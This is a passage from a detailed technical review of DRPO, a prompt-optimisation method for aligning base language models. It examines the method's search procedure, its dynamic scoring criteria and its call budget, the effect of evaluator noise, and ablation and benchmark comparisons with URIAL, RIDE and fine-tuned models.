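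In PromptAgent, the feedback came from definite mistakes, and Wang and colleagues scored each new prompt by its accuracy on questions they had set aside. DRPO has no such check, and a single call to GPT-4 Turbo produces both the score and the comments. If GPT-4 Turbo rates a confident falsehood as accurate, the draft's score is too high and the comments passed to the optimiser don't mention the error.

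### Keeping two drafts alive

If every draft led to three rewrites, and each of those to three more, there would be about 3.5 billion drafts after 20 rounds. Keeping only the best draft at each round takes little compute, but it discards any draft that is slightly worse at that point and might have led to a better one later. Beam search is a compromise that keeps a fixed number of drafts at every round.

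Three settings control the search. The width $W$ is the number of drafts kept, $M$ is the number of rewrites made from each, and the depth $D$ is the number of rounds. For system prompts, Singla and colleagues set $W = 2$, $M = 3$ and $D = 20$. In a typical round, the search rewrites each of the two drafts three times and keeps the best two of the six rewrites. After the twentieth round, the top draft becomes the system prompt.

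Beam search looks only at current scores, whereas PromptAgent's more elaborate search follows a draft through several further revisions before judging how promising it is. In Singla and colleagues' tests, PromptAgent's search performed slightly better than two simpler ones.

In the pseudocode, old drafts do not compete with their own rewrites. If all six rewrites are worse than the two drafts they came from, the search still continues with the best two of the six. It also returns the best prompt from the last round, which may not be the best it found overall. The optimiser sees a list of earlier drafts, so it could restore something useful that a later draft lost. But its instructions describe each draft on the list as an improvement on the one before, and nothing in the procedure checks that this is true.

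### Choosing criteria for each query

Many earlier prompt searches scored every answer in a task by the same rule. That doesn't suit general conversation, where a fixed rule could mean scoring a love poem on factuality or the answer to a tax question on creativity. Singla and colleagues' main innovation, dynamic rewarding, lets the scoring criteria depend on the query.

They wrote a list of 14 criteria, each with a one-sentence definition: helpfulness, clarity, factuality, depth, engagement, conciseness, safety, compliance with the query's instructions, limitations, critical thinking, creativity, interactivity, empathy and cultural sensitivity. Before looking at any answer, a language model analyses the query's topic, the user's aim and any ambiguities or likely difficulties. It then selects between two and five criteria, and it may invent new ones. The evaluator rates the answer from 1 to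 5 on each, with a short reason for each rating. The reward is the plain average:

$$\mathcal{R}(y \mid \mathbb{R}_x) = \frac{1}{|\mathbb{R}_x|} \sum_{r \in \mathbb{R}_x} r(y)$$

where $|\mathbb{R}_x|$ is the number of criteria selected and $r(y)$ is the answer's rating on one of them.

Singla and colleagues give the example of a model with outdated knowledge that pretends to answer a question about the latest news. Suppose the query is "What are today's main headlines?" and the draft prompt is "You are a helpful assistant." The model makes up three plausible headlines. The evaluator's feedback is that the model has no access to today's news, so the optimiser adds a line to the prompt stating that the model has no live data. The model's next response includes this limitation and a list of news sites. The ratings below are invented to illustrate the arithmetic.

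| Criterion selected | Made-up headlines | Honest answer |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 2 | 3 |
| Clarity | 5 | 5 |
| Factuality | 1 | 5 |
| Limitations | 1 | 5 |
| **Reward** | **2.25** | **4.50** |

The choice of criteria strongly affects the rewards. Suppose the evaluator always used helpfulness, clarity, factuality, depth and engagement. Three made-up headlines might well earn 4 for both depth and engagement, while a short admission of ignorance earns 2 and 3. The rewards would then be 3.2 for the headlines and 3.6 for the admission. The gap would shrink from 2.25 points to 0.4, which a small error by the evaluator could reverse.

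However, the plain average gives safety no priority. In another example with invented ratings, a user asks for help with a crime. Detailed instructions that score 5 for helpfulness, clarity and depth but 1 for safety get a reward of 4.0. A brief refusal that scores 3 for helpfulness, 5 for clarity, 2 for depth and 5 for safety gets only 3.75. A sensible evaluator would probably lower the dangerous answer's helpfulness score too, but the formula does not require this. A rule that any answer scoring 1 for safety automatically loses would prevent the problem.

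Rewards from different queries are also hard to compare. A 4.5 for the headlines and a 4.0 for a poem measure different things, and some queries are easier than others. Rewards within a round are comparable if all the drafts are scored on the same query and criteria, but the highest reward of the whole run would be a poor guide to the best prompt.

### First stage: revising sixteen answers

The first stage produces the in-context examples. Singla and colleagues started with 16 pairs of queries and answers. Three came from URIAL, the hand-written prompt by Lin and colleagues, and GPT-4 Turbo generated the other 13. Half of the examples show the model how to handle malicious queries, and the rest show it how to present answers well when a query asks for information.

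In this stage, the state is the example answer. The evaluator rates it and comments, the optimiser rewrites it, and they repeat this five times for each example. Singla and colleagues present this as beam search too, but the beam width is one and each round produces only one rewrite, so there are no alternatives to choose from. The fifth rewrite is kept even if an earlier one scored higher.

This stage doesn't use the model that the developer wants to align, so the same 16 examples can serve any model, and GPT-4 Turbo wrote or rewrote every answer the model will imitate.

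### Second stage: a system prompt for one model

The second stage starts from a basic prompt such as "You are a helpful assistant" and tests drafts on 180 seed queries that Singla and colleagues collected. About 48% came from AlpacaEval, a collection of instructions for testing chat assistants, 29% from LIMA's data, and 23% from a collection of people's attempts to provoke harmful answers. None of these queries appears in the final test set.

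For each query, the software retrieves the two most similar of the 16 examples. It finds them with a sentence transformer, a small model that converts a text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. A request for help with a burglary should therefore tend to retrieve an example of a refusal. The software also does this when the finished prompt is in use, so every user gets the same system prompt followed by two examples that depend on the query.

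To rewrite the system prompt, the optimiser receives the current draft, the query, the model's answer, the evaluator's ratings and reasons, and the earlier drafts. Singla and colleagues also wrote a long set of instructions that restrict its changes. The new prompt should open with general guidance about being a helpful and ethical assistant, followed by at most eight bullet points, and the optimiser may add no more than two points at a time. It must write a prompt for all kinds of queries, not just the current one, and must not delete a useful point merely because the current query doesn't need it.

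These rules let lessons accumulate in the prompt. A line that the optimiser adds after a question about the news can stay there for the next ten rounds, even if none of them is about the news.

The instructions also specify some of the content. The optimiser must mention limitations "like no access to internet/real-time data", tell the model not to answer malicious questions, and include tips for sounding less like a robot. It would therefore probably have included the line about live data in the headlines example even if the model had not failed.

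### Counting the calls

Singla and colleagues give formulas for the number of times the procedure calls a language model. In the second stage, each of the $W \times M \times D = 2 \times 3 \times 20 = 120$ new drafts requires three calls: one to write it, one to answer a query with it and one to evaluate the answer. Selecting criteria takes one more call for each round:

$$3 \times 120 + 20 = 380$$

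In the first stage, each example needs one call to select criteria, five evaluations and five rewrites:

$$(1 + 5 + 5) \times 16 = 176$$

| Type of call | Sixteen examples | System prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Selecting criteria | 16 | 20 |
| Writing new drafts | 80 | 120 |
| Answering a query with the model to be aligned | 0 | 120 |
| Evaluating answers | 80 | 120 |
| **Total** | **176** | **380** |

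The procedure takes 556 calls for the first model and only 360 for a second, because it can reuse the examples and the criteria already selected for the seed queries. The formula slightly overcounts the drafts, since the first round starts from one draft and so produces three rewrites, not six. The true number is 117.

### One query per draft

The procedure needs so few calls because it decides whether to keep each draft from one answer to one query. The formula for the number of calls includes exactly one answer and one evaluation per draft. The pseudocode shows the score of the old draft but not the score that ranks its rewrites, so it is unclear whether the query used to test them is the current one or the next.

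The formula also allows only one new query per round, so a run of 20 rounds uses 20 of the 180 seed queries, and the other 160 have no influence on the prompt. If the 20 are chosen at random, about five will be attempts to provoke harm. The small sample is a concern because Yu and colleagues found that longer prompts need more sample queries, and the finished prompts run to around 200 words.

A simple calculation shows how unreliable such a test can be. Suppose one draft is better than another by $d$ points on average, and that the gap between them varies from query to query with a standard deviation of $s$. If the gap is roughly normally distributed, the chance that a test on $n$ queries ranks the better draft first is

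$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{d\sqrt{n}}{s}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. With the invented but plausible values $d = 0.2$ and $s = 0.8$, the chance is 60% for one query, not much better than tossing a coin, and 96% for 50 queries.

Ratings on a five-point scale also produce ties. The average of ratings on two criteria can take only nine values, so six competent drafts may well share two or three of them. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) tested judges on pairs of answers with a known preference. On a scale from 1 to 5, Llama 70B rated the preferred answer higher in only 50.1% of pairs, and InternLM2.5 20B in 16.9%. Many of the other pairs were ties.

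The evaluator also adds noise, because an LLM judge may rate the same answer differently each time. In the same work, at least one in five ratings differed from the judge's most common score. *Rating Roulette* (2025) ran several judges three times on MT-Bench, a set of open-ended conversations. Qwen 3, the most consistent judge, gave the same judgement all three times in only 61.3% of cases. GPT-4 Turbo was not among the judges tested and may be more consistent. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) separates this run-to-run instability from other problems, including sensitivity to the wording of the judge's instructions and disagreement between different judges. Averaging repeated ratings would reduce only the run-to-run instability.

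Earlier prompt searches tested their candidates more thoroughly. In *Automatic Prompt Optimization with "Gradient Descent" and Beam Search*, Pryzant, Iter and colleagues (2023) gave each candidate between 12 and 50 evaluations on average, concentrating them on the most promising candidates. All the searches they compared worked less well near the low end of that range. At 50 evaluations per candidate, DRPO would need about 6,000 answers and 6,000 evaluations, instead of 120 of each.

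### What noise does to a search

Another problem is the winner's curse. The draft with the best of several noisy scores is likely to have been lucky as well as good, so its score tends to exaggerate its quality. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, measured this with Qwen models that rewrote their own instructions for classifying questions, sorting bank customers' messages and solving maths problems. In each round, the model wrote four rewrites, and the best one replaced the current instruction if it scored higher on a small selection set. Hu and Tang then checked the results on 600 questions not used in the search.

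When the selection set had 16 questions, the final instruction scored 13 to 20 percentage points higher on it than on the 600 questions. With 256 questions in the selection set, the gap was 1 to 5 points. Most rewrites after the first made the instruction worse. Only 4% to 39% improved it, depending on the model and task, and using a stronger model to write them made little difference.

A selection set of 100 examples is not always enough either. *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026) examined a run of the prompt optimiser GEPA that chose among nine candidates on 100 questions requiring several facts. The winner scored 1.3 points higher than the starting prompt. By chance alone, the best of nine equally good candidates would typically have come out 2.6 points ahead.

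Singla and colleagues tested the finished prompts on separate queries, so the winner's curse does not inflate DRPO's published results. It could still make the search choose poorly. Hu and Tang analyse mathematically a search that, like DRPO's, uses fresh questions in every round. They show that if the rewrites do slight harm and hardly differ from one another, performance can gradually decline even though every accepted change looks like an improvement. Their search at least keeps the current instruction when no rewrite scores higher, whereas DRPO's pseudocode replaces it every time.

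DRPO may suffer less than this comparison suggests. Hu and Tang scored each answer as right or wrong, while DRPO's evaluator gives graded ratings with reasons. A score can only help the optimiser choose between drafts, but a comment such as "the answer invents headlines" shows what to change. Even if DRPO chose among the six rewrites at random, all six would respond to a comment on a real answer, and the rules against deleting useful points would preserve much of what earlier rounds added. DRPO may therefore work more by accumulating advice than by selecting the best draft.

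Testing each candidate on fewer queries also lets the search try more candidates. When Hu and Tang gave GEPA a fixed budget, a larger selection set did not produce detectably better prompts, because the smaller set allowed about ten times as much search. In their own loops, a larger set helped with classifying questions but not with maths.

Singla and colleagues acknowledge that the evaluator's feedback was sometimes too critical, but argue that the search limits the damage. It can limit the damage only when the next test exposes the fault. Suppose the evaluator's feedback is that an answer is too long, and the optimiser rewrites the prompt to require very short answers. If the new draft is then tested with "What is the capital of France?", it will do well and be kept, because a very short answer is enough for that query.

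Hu and Tang recommend scoring the starting and current instructions on questions that the search has never used. With 64 such questions, this removed the average bias in the reported gain, although a single estimate was still typically off by about 6 points. DRPO already has 160 unused seed queries that could serve this purpose. Running the last few drafts on all of them would show whether the later rounds had helped, and would give much better evidence for choosing among the drafts than one answer each.

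### What the finished prompts contain

Singla and colleagues print the full system prompts for the small base model Mistral 7B and for GPT-3.5 Turbo, which OpenAI had already trained with RLHF. Both prompts begin with the words "As a helpful and ethical assistant" and ask for accurate, engaging and clear answers. Singla and colleagues interpret several differences between the prompts as corrections of each model's weaknesses. Comparing the prompts' phrases with the instructions given to the optimiser shows which ones the search could have discovered.

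| Model | Phrase in the finished prompt | Did the optimiser's instructions ask for it? |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | "You do not have access to the internet or real-time data" | Yes, in nearly the same words |
| Mistral 7B | "Avoid a robotic tone" | Yes |
| Mistral 7B | "avoiding unnecessary repetition" | No |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | "inability to access real-time data" | Yes |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | "avoiding overly technical jargon" | No |
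| GPT-3.5 Turbo | "mindful of the user's cognitive load" | No |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | "delve into authorial intent" | No |

The phrase about repetition is the most convincing correction. Small base models often get stuck repeating the same words, and Singla and colleagues note that GPT-3.5 Turbo does not have this problem. The advice to GPT-3.5 about jargon and cognitive load fits a more capable model that tends "to overcomplicate things", as Singla and colleagues put it on their conference poster. The evaluator did not identify this problem entirely on its own, because the definition of conciseness in its list of criteria already warned against unnecessary complexity and verbosity.

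Advice about authorial intent is stranger in a general prompt for a chat assistant, because few users ask what a novelist meant. The most likely explanation is that one of the 20 queries was about literature and the optimiser turned what it learned from that query into advice for all queries, despite the instruction to keep the prompt general. The GPT-3.5 prompt also includes advice to be cautious when speculating about "historical 'what-ifs'", which probably has a similar origin.

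Showing that a phrase corrects a weakness of one model would require repeating the search several times with different queries and checking whether the phrase kept appearing for that model and not for others. Singla and colleagues did swap prompts between Mistral 7B and Llama 2 70B, and each model performed best with its own prompt, but only by a small margin.

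## How well did the optimised prompts score, and which part did the work?

With DRPO's prompts, two of three base models scored higher than their developers' fine-tuned versions, and the fine-tuned models improved too. Most of the improvement came from the in-context examples. The optimised system prompt added little once the examples were included.

### The test queries and the marking scheme

Lin and colleagues drew the 800 ordinary queries in just-eval-instruct from AlpacaEval (420), the LIMA study (300) and MT-Bench (80). These queries include everyday questions, maths, coding, role-play and creative writing. Half of the 200 safety queries are people's attempts to provoke harmful answers, and the other half come from MaliciousInstruct, a list of malicious requests.

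The judge scores one answer at a time, with no correct answer for comparison, and gives a short reason for each score. Helpfulness measures how well the answer deals with the query, clarity how well organised it is, factuality whether it is true, depth how much detail it gives, and engagement whether it sounds natural and human. The average weights all five equally, so engagement counts as much as factuality.

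Lin and colleagues used GPT-4 to judge answers to the ordinary queries and ChatGPT to judge the safety ones. Human annotators approved 94.1% of a sample of the reasons GPT-4 gave, and when people compared pairs of answers, they agreed with the GPT-based verdicts 87.8% of the time. The 94.1% figure is weaker evidence, because it is easier to approve a plausible reason than to reach the same judgement independently.

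The test queries also resemble the seed queries that DRPO used to optimise the prompts. AlpacaEval and LIMA supplied most of the seed queries and nine tenths of the ordinary test queries. Singla and colleagues did not use any query in both sets, but the results show how the prompts perform on familiar kinds of query. One version of GPT-4 Turbo guided the search and another marked the results, so the marks are not independent of the feedback that shaped the prompts.

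### URIAL, the hand-written prompt to beat

URIAL's prompt is 671 words long. Its system prompt, which Lin and colleagues adapted from the one for Llama 2's chat models, describes a "helpful, respectful, and honest assistant" that gives detailed, well-structured and engaging answers and may decline controversial requests. In the three examples that follow, one user asks for common types of renewable energy, another asks how a detective can get a confession without violating a suspect's rights, and a third asks for the best way to torture a friend who stole money. The first two answers open with a greeting, give a numbered list and close with a remark to the user. In the third, the assistant sympathises, declines, and suggests talking to someone or reporting the theft.

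This style made a large difference. The original test averaged scores for six qualities, including safety. Llama 2 7B scored 2.90 with only a template marking where the query ended and the answer began. Plain examples raised its score to 3.18, and examples retrieved for their similarity to each query raised it to 3.72. URIAL's three fixed examples and system prompt raised it to 4.33, below the chat model's 4.47.

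With URIAL, stronger base models scored higher than their fine-tuned versions. Mistral 7B scored 4.63, against 4.44 for Mistral 7B Instruct, and Llama 2 70B scored 4.74, against 4.67 for its chat version. When people compared answers to 100 queries, they preferred Mistral with URIAL in 20.0% of cases and Mistral Instruct in 8.9%. They saw no difference in the other 71.1%, so a gap of a few hundredths of a point between two methods may mean little in practice.

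### DRPO's scores

Singla and colleagues reran URIAL with a newer judge, which they say is stricter. The scores below average the five qualities other than safety, so they are not directly comparable with the original ones.

| Model | Basic prompt | URIAL | DRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, base | 2.10 | 3.56 | 4.06 |
| Mistral 7B, fine-tuned | 3.66 | unreliable | 4.06 |
| Llama 2 70B, base | 2.02 | 3.97 | 4.23 |
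| Llama 2 70B, fine-tuned | 4.07 | 4.17 | 4.36 |
| Llama 3 8B, base | 1.83 | unreliable | 3.88 |
| Llama 3 8B, fine-tuned | 4.07 | 4.26 | 4.40 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, fine-tuned | 4.14 | 4.21 | 4.55 |
| GPT-4, fine-tuned | 4.24 | not reported | not reported |

The table omits two URIAL scores because the paper gives identical figures for the Llama 3 8B base model and Mistral 7B Instruct: 3.94, 4.51, 3.69, 2.99 and 3.75 on the five qualities, for an average of 3.78. Two different models are unlikely to match on all five to two decimal places, so at least one row is probably a copying error. The version Singla and colleagues published in the conference proceedings contains the same two rows. DRPO's lead over URIAL on these two models is therefore unknown.

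According to the abstract, DRPO enables base models to outperform their fine-tuned counterparts. Mistral 7B did so by 0.40 points and Llama 2 70B by 0.16, but the Llama 3 8B base model scored only 3.88 with DRPO, against 4.07 for the fine-tuned version. In discussing the results, Singla and colleagues claim only that DRPO can do this for strong base models such as Mistral 7B and Llama 2 70B.

Even the two successes compare a base model with an optimised prompt to a fine-tuned model with a basic one. A developer who has the fine-tuned model could optimise its prompt too. When both versions use DRPO prompts, the two versions of Mistral 7B tie at 4.06, while the fine-tuned version scores 0.13 points higher for Llama 2 70B and 0.52 higher for Llama 3 8B. Mistral 7B Instruct had only supervised fine-tuning, which may be why a prompt could match it, but three pairs of models are too few to confirm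 this.

### What improved

Depth and engagement account for 72% to 87% of the total improvement in each of the four fine-tuned models. GPT-3.5 Turbo is the clearest case. With DRPO's prompt it scores 4.55 overall, against 4.24 for GPT-4 with a basic prompt. The whole lead comes from depth (4.07 against 3.49) and engagement (4.58 against 3.53). The two models are almost level on helpfulness (4.67 and 4.71), clarity (4.92 and 4.93) and factuality (4.53 and 4.52). DRPO's prompt calls for storytelling, analogies and a conversational tone, and GPT-3.5 Turbo evidently used them.

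When both versions used DRPO prompts, the base version of Llama 2 70B scored higher for factuality than the chat version (4.23 against 4.10), and the base version of Mistral 7B also beat its fine-tuned version (3.97 against 3.80). Fine-tuning may have made these models lose some knowledge. Lin and colleagues give an example in which Mistral 7B Instruct, asked whether Facebook had changed its corporate name, wrongly answered no, while the base model with URIAL's prompt named Meta Platforms. But for Llama 3 8B, the fine-tuned version scored higher than the base version (4.16 against 3.84).

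Singla and colleagues also found that Llama 2 70B improved in every subject except maths, where its score fell slightly. This fits the earlier evidence that prompts are better at changing how a model answers than at improving its calculations.

### Examples against instructions

Singla and colleagues removed one part of the alignment prompt at a time to find out which part mattered. The table also includes their scores for the basic prompt alone. Wherever the optimised system prompt is missing, the model received a basic one instead.

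| Model | Neither part | System prompt only | Two examples only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, base | 2.10 | not reported | 4.04 | 4.06 |
| Mistral 7B, fine-tuned | 3.66 | 3.67 | 4.04 | 4.06 |
| Llama 2 70B, base | 2.02 | 3.63 | 4.17 | 4.23 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 4.14 | 4.34 | 4.42 | 4.55 |

Removing the optimised system prompt lowers the score by 0.02 points for each version of Mistral, 0.06 for Llama 2 70B and 0.13 for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Removing the examples lowers it by 0.39 for the fine-tuned Mistral, 0.60 for Llama 2 70B and 0.21 for GPT-3.5 Turbo.

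This does not make the system prompt useless by itself. On Llama 2 70B it adds 1.61 points when there are no examples, but only 0.06 when there are. Presumably both parts can get a base model to behave like an assistant, so whichever comes first gets most of the credit. One way to divide the credit fairly is to average over the two orders. If $v$ is the score, $\mathcal{P}$ the optimised system prompt and $\mathcal{I}$ the examples, the examples' share of the improvement is

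$$\frac{1}{2}\Big(\big[v(\mathcal{I}) - v(\varnothing)\big] + \big[v(\mathcal{P},\mathcal{I}) - v(\mathcal{P})\big]\Big)$$

where $\varnothing$ means neither part. For Llama 2 70B this gives the examples 1.38 of the 2.21 points gained, or 62%. Their share is 60% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 96% for the fine-tuned Mistral.

Any model can reuse the 16 examples, so a developer deciding whether to run the second stage of DRPO needs to know how much a new system prompt adds to them. For the three open models, a new prompt added 0.06 points or less and took about 360 calls to language models to optimise. GPT-3.5 Turbo gained more, perhaps because it follows long instructions better. Singla and colleagues similarly assume that models which are better at following instructions have more to gain from DRPO.

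More examples did not help. Mistral 7B Instruct did best with two, and Singla and colleagues concluded that the quality of the examples matters more than their number. Lin and colleagues had found a similar result with URIAL. Llama 2 70B scored 4.62 with the system prompt and only the renewable-energy example, 4.74 with all three examples, and 3.33 with neither examples nor system prompt.

### Did the search matter?

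Singla and colleagues also compared search methods, using Mistral 7B Instruct. Beam search produced a system prompt that scored 4.06. Greedy search, which keeps only one draft per round and so needs about half as much computation, produced one that scored 4.02, as did Monte Carlo search, which sampled 120 rewrites without building on the best ones. They took this difference as evidence that a thoughtful search is necessary.

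The optimised prompts look less impressive against the previous table, where the model scored 4.04 with the same examples and a basic system prompt. Both alternative searches therefore ended slightly below this unoptimised prompt, and beam search ended slightly above it.

The test of dynamic rewarding gave a similar result for system prompts but a different one for examples. In the static version, the evaluator always used the six criteria from just-eval-instruct. This should have helped, since the search was optimising for the same qualities that the test would measure. With a system prompt from the static search and the usual examples, the model scored 4.02, again below the basic prompt. With examples from the static search, the score fell to 3.86.

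That loss of 0.20 is the best evidence for dynamic rewarding, and it comes from the first stage, which revises the examples. A fixed list may produce worse comments by requiring advice on qualities that don't suit the query. But Singla and colleagues did not report testing the 16 unrevised examples, so the value of the five rounds of rewriting is unknown.

The scores from swapping prompts between models, mentioned earlier, show equally small differences. All the versions below used the same pool of examples.

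| Model | Prompt optimised for Mistral | Prompt optimised for Llama | Basic prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, base | 4.06 | 4.03 | 4.04 |
| Llama 2 70B, base | 4.19 | 4.23 | 4.17 |

Llama improves by 0.02 points when it uses Mistral's prompt instead of the basic one, while Mistral does slightly worse with Llama's prompt than with the basic one. Singla and colleagues cite Llama's result when they write that a transferred prompt can bring "significant alignment improvements".

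### How big a difference counts

Singla and colleagues report no error bars and no repeated searches. The reasoning used earlier for two competing drafts gives a rough idea of which differences are large enough to take seriously. With the same invented standard deviation of $s = 0.8$ for the gap on a single query, the standard error of the average gap over the $n = 800$ test queries is

$$\frac{s}{\sqrt{n}} \approx 0.03$$

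A difference would then have to be nearly 0.06 for us to be reasonably confident that it wasn't due to the choice of test queries. The 0.02 that Mistral gains from its system prompt and the 0.04 between beam search and greedy search are both too small. Llama's 0.06 is borderline. GPT-3.5 Turbo's 0.13, the 0.20 from dynamic rewarding in the examples, and the losses from removing the examples are all well above the threshold.

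Even this gives the comparisons between searches too much credit, because it treats the prompts as fixed. Running beam search again would produce a different prompt, which might score 4.01 or 4.09. Singla and colleagues set the models to choose the most probable token at each step to make the answers reproducible, but this doesn't remove variation in the search. To show that beam search is better than greedy search, they would have to run each several times and compare the averages.

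### What makes an example good

If the examples do most of the work, it makes sense to optimise them more carefully. Hua, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *RIDE*, started by measuring how much each candidate example changes a base model's answers. For an example $c$ and a quality $v$, such as clarity, they defined its value impact as

$$\frac{1}{|Q|} \sum_{q \in Q} \big[\, v(\mathcal{B}(q, c)) - v(\mathcal{B}(q)) \,\big]$$

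where $\mathcal{B}(q)$ is the model's answer to the query $q$ without the example, $\mathcal{B}(q, c)$ is its answer with the example, and $Q$ is a set of 50 queries from just-eval-instruct that they kept out of the final test. An LLM judge gave the scores. The most helpful candidate explained how to make coffee in a French press, in numbered steps. It raised the model's clarity by 0.85 points but lowered its engagement by 0.70.

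Hua and colleagues then had GPT-4o rewrite the answers in the 20 best ordinary examples to be longer and friendlier, with an introduction, a list and a summary. The average value impact across all six qualities rose from 0.18 to 1.02. They describe the rewrite as a change of style, although a longer answer also contains more information.

Rewriting the safety examples in the same long and friendly style made them much less effective. The 20 best had originally raised the model's safety score by 1.93 points on average, but after the rewrite they raised it by only 0.31. Versions whose answers instead refused first, then explained why and offered constructive advice, raised it by 2.19. An example's style can therefore matter as much as its subject, and the best style depends on the kind of request.

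The choice of examples mattered less. Hua and colleagues repeated the procedure with randomly picked candidates, which they restyled and combined in the same way. The best mixed set of three had a value impact of 1.43, compared with 1.53 when they started from the highest-ranked candidates. They concluded that ranking is necessary, but restyling looks far more important. Lin and colleagues also found little difference when they replaced all three of URIAL's examples, with Mistral's score going from 4.63 to 4.64.

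The final RIDE prompt keeps URIAL's system prompt but replaces its examples with two restyled ordinary examples and one example of a refusal. Its average score, including safety, was barely higher than URIAL's with GPT-4o as the judge.

| Base model | URIAL | RIDE |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 4.15 | 4.16 |
| Mistral 7B | 4.50 | 4.60 |
| OLMo 7B | 3.51 | 3.48 |

The paper's abstract gives a larger gain on just-eval-instruct, from 4.34 to 4.56, but its tables list those scores under AlpacaEval. OLMo can read only 2,048 tokens at a time, so Hua and colleagues had to cut parts of the examples to fit. Mistral's answers with RIDE were 18% longer than with URIAL, which may have raised their scores.

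Part of DRPO's half-point lead over URIAL on Mistral may reflect an unusually poor result for URIAL. Lin and colleagues found that the Mistral base model with URIAL beat Mistral 7B Instruct, and so did Hua and colleagues, by 4.50 to 4.03. In the tests by Singla and colleagues, the base model with URIAL lost by 3.56 to 3.66. A stricter judge would lower both scores but would not necessarily reverse their order. The three studies used different judges and settings, so the cause of the reversal is unclear. None of them compared DRPO with RIDE directly.

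### The missing safety scores

Singla and colleagues left the safety scores out of their results because every method scored consistently high. They call this a good sign that prompting can produce "very safe models", but the 200 queries could equally have been too easy to reveal differences between the methods. Without the scores, readers cannot check whether safety fell as depth and engagement improved.

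Other results on the same benchmark show that leaving out the refusal example can lower safety. When Hua and colleagues used three ordinary examples and no refusal, Mistral's safety score was 4.13, compared with 4.89 under URIAL. Its overall average was still slightly higher, at 4.55 against 4.50, because longer and livelier answers made up for the lower safety score. Llama 2 7B scored only 2.81 on safety without a refusal example, against 4.42 with URIAL. Some base models score low on safety even with URIAL's full prompt, as OLMo 7B did at 2.70.

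The omission also limits what we can conclude about system prompts. When Lin and colleagues gave Llama 2 70B their system prompt and only the renewable-energy example, its safety score was 4.88, up from 1.50 with neither. The example didn't show the model how to refuse, so the instructions probably account for much of the gain. DRPO's system prompt may likewise improve safety more than it improves the five qualities that Singla and colleagues reported, especially when a harmful query resembles none of the examples in the pool.

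## Does prompting still match fine-tuning on other tests?

DRPO's results, and most of URIAL's, come from just-eval-instruct, which scores single answers. On tests with follow-up questions, and with most newer models, a prompted base model usually does worse than its fine-tuned version. Prompting does better when a developer has only a few examples or can explain in a short text what makes an answer good.

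### Nine pairs of models on MT-Bench

In *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) tested URIAL's prompt on MT-Bench. This benchmark has 80 questions in eight categories, including maths, coding, writing and role-play, and each question has a follow-up that builds on the first answer. GPT-4 scores both answers out of 10. The table compares each base model using URIAL's prompt with the fine-tuned version from the same developer.

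| Model | First question: URIAL | First question: fine-tuned | Follow-up: URIAL | Follow-up: fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 5.75 | 7.14 | 3.91 | 5.91 |
| Llama 2 70B | 7.61 | 7.37 | 6.61 | 7.03 |
| Llama 3 8B | 6.84 | 8.29 | 4.65 | 7.42 |
| Llama 3 70B | 7.71 | 8.96 | 5.09 | 8.51 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.95 | 8.27 | 5.31 | 7.73 |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 7.49 | 7.31 | 5.86 | 6.39 |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 6.99 | 8.06 | 5.55 | 7.21 |
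| Mixtral 8x22B | 8.28 | 8.78 | 7.14 | 8.25 |
| GPT-4 | 7.96 | 8.96 | 5.04 | 9.03 |

The fine-tuned model had the higher average score over both questions in all nine pairs. Llama 3 8B scored 5.75 with the prompt and 7.86 after fine-tuning, and GPT-4 scored 6.50 and 8.99. Across the nine pairs, the mean gap was 0.84 points on the first question and 2.04 on the follow-up.

The prompted base model won on the first question for only two models, Llama 2 70B and the first version of Mistral 7B. Lin and colleagues had used both in their original tests, and DRPO's only wins over fine-tuned models came from the same two families. The wins may therefore be due more to something about these models, or to weak fine-tuning by their developers, than to the general power of prompts.

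For most models, the gap between prompting and fine-tuning was widest in subjects that need precision. Llama 3.1 8B with URIAL scored 3.25 in maths, against 6.50 for the fine-tuned version, but 9.00 against 9.80 in the humanities. GPT-4 was an exception. Its base model came fairly close to the fine-tuned one in maths (5.98 against 6.80) but fell far short in the humanities (5.93 against 9.95).

### Newer models on the original test

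*In-context Learning vs. Instruction Tuning* (Ponce and Etchegoyhen, 2025) returned to just-eval-instruct with newer models, the Llama 3 series and EuroLLM, a family built for European languages. Its results help to show whether the change of test or the change of models hurt URIAL. The scores below are averages of GPT-4's ratings on the five qualities other than safety.

| Model | Base, no examples | Base with URIAL | Fine-tuned |
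|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.45 | 3.85 | 4.62 |
| EuroLLM 9B | 3.78 | 4.27 | 4.29 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1.99 | 2.70 | 4.20 |
| EuroLLM 1.7B | 1.68 | 2.96 | 3.28 |

The test alone can't explain URIAL's poor results, because Llama 3.1 8B falls well short here too. The type of fine-tuning may matter more. Meta trained its Llama models on preferences as well as example answers, whereas EuroLLM's developers used only supervised fine-tuning, and prompting nearly matched fine-tuning for the larger EuroLLM. DRPO's tie with Mistral 7B Instruct, which also had only supervised fine-tuning, fits this explanation. If it is right, a prompt can replace supervised fine-tuning more easily than it can replace preference training, though Llama and EuroLLM also differ in their pre-training data.

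Tests in English may also overstate how closely prompting matches fine-tuning. With EuroLLM 9B, the gap between URIAL and fine-tuning was 0.02 points in English, 0.36 in Spanish and 0.32 in French. English made up half of the model's training data, and Spanish and French about 6% each. In Basque, a Llama model adapted to the language scored 2.98 with no examples, 3.99 with URIAL and 4.57 after fine-tuning.

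Average scores can also hide unusable answers. Ponce and Etchegoyhen counted how often a model wrote unrequested computer code or kept going until it ran out of space. The smallest Llama model did one or the other on 23.75% of English queries with no examples, and still did so on 13.40% with URIAL. Its fine-tuned version did so less often.

### How the model picks its words

A language model produces a probability for every possible next token, and the software running it needs a rule for choosing one. These decoding settings belong to neither the weights nor the prompt, but they can strongly affect a base model's answers. The most important is the temperature $T$. If the model gives token $i$ a score of $z_i$, the software picks that token with probability

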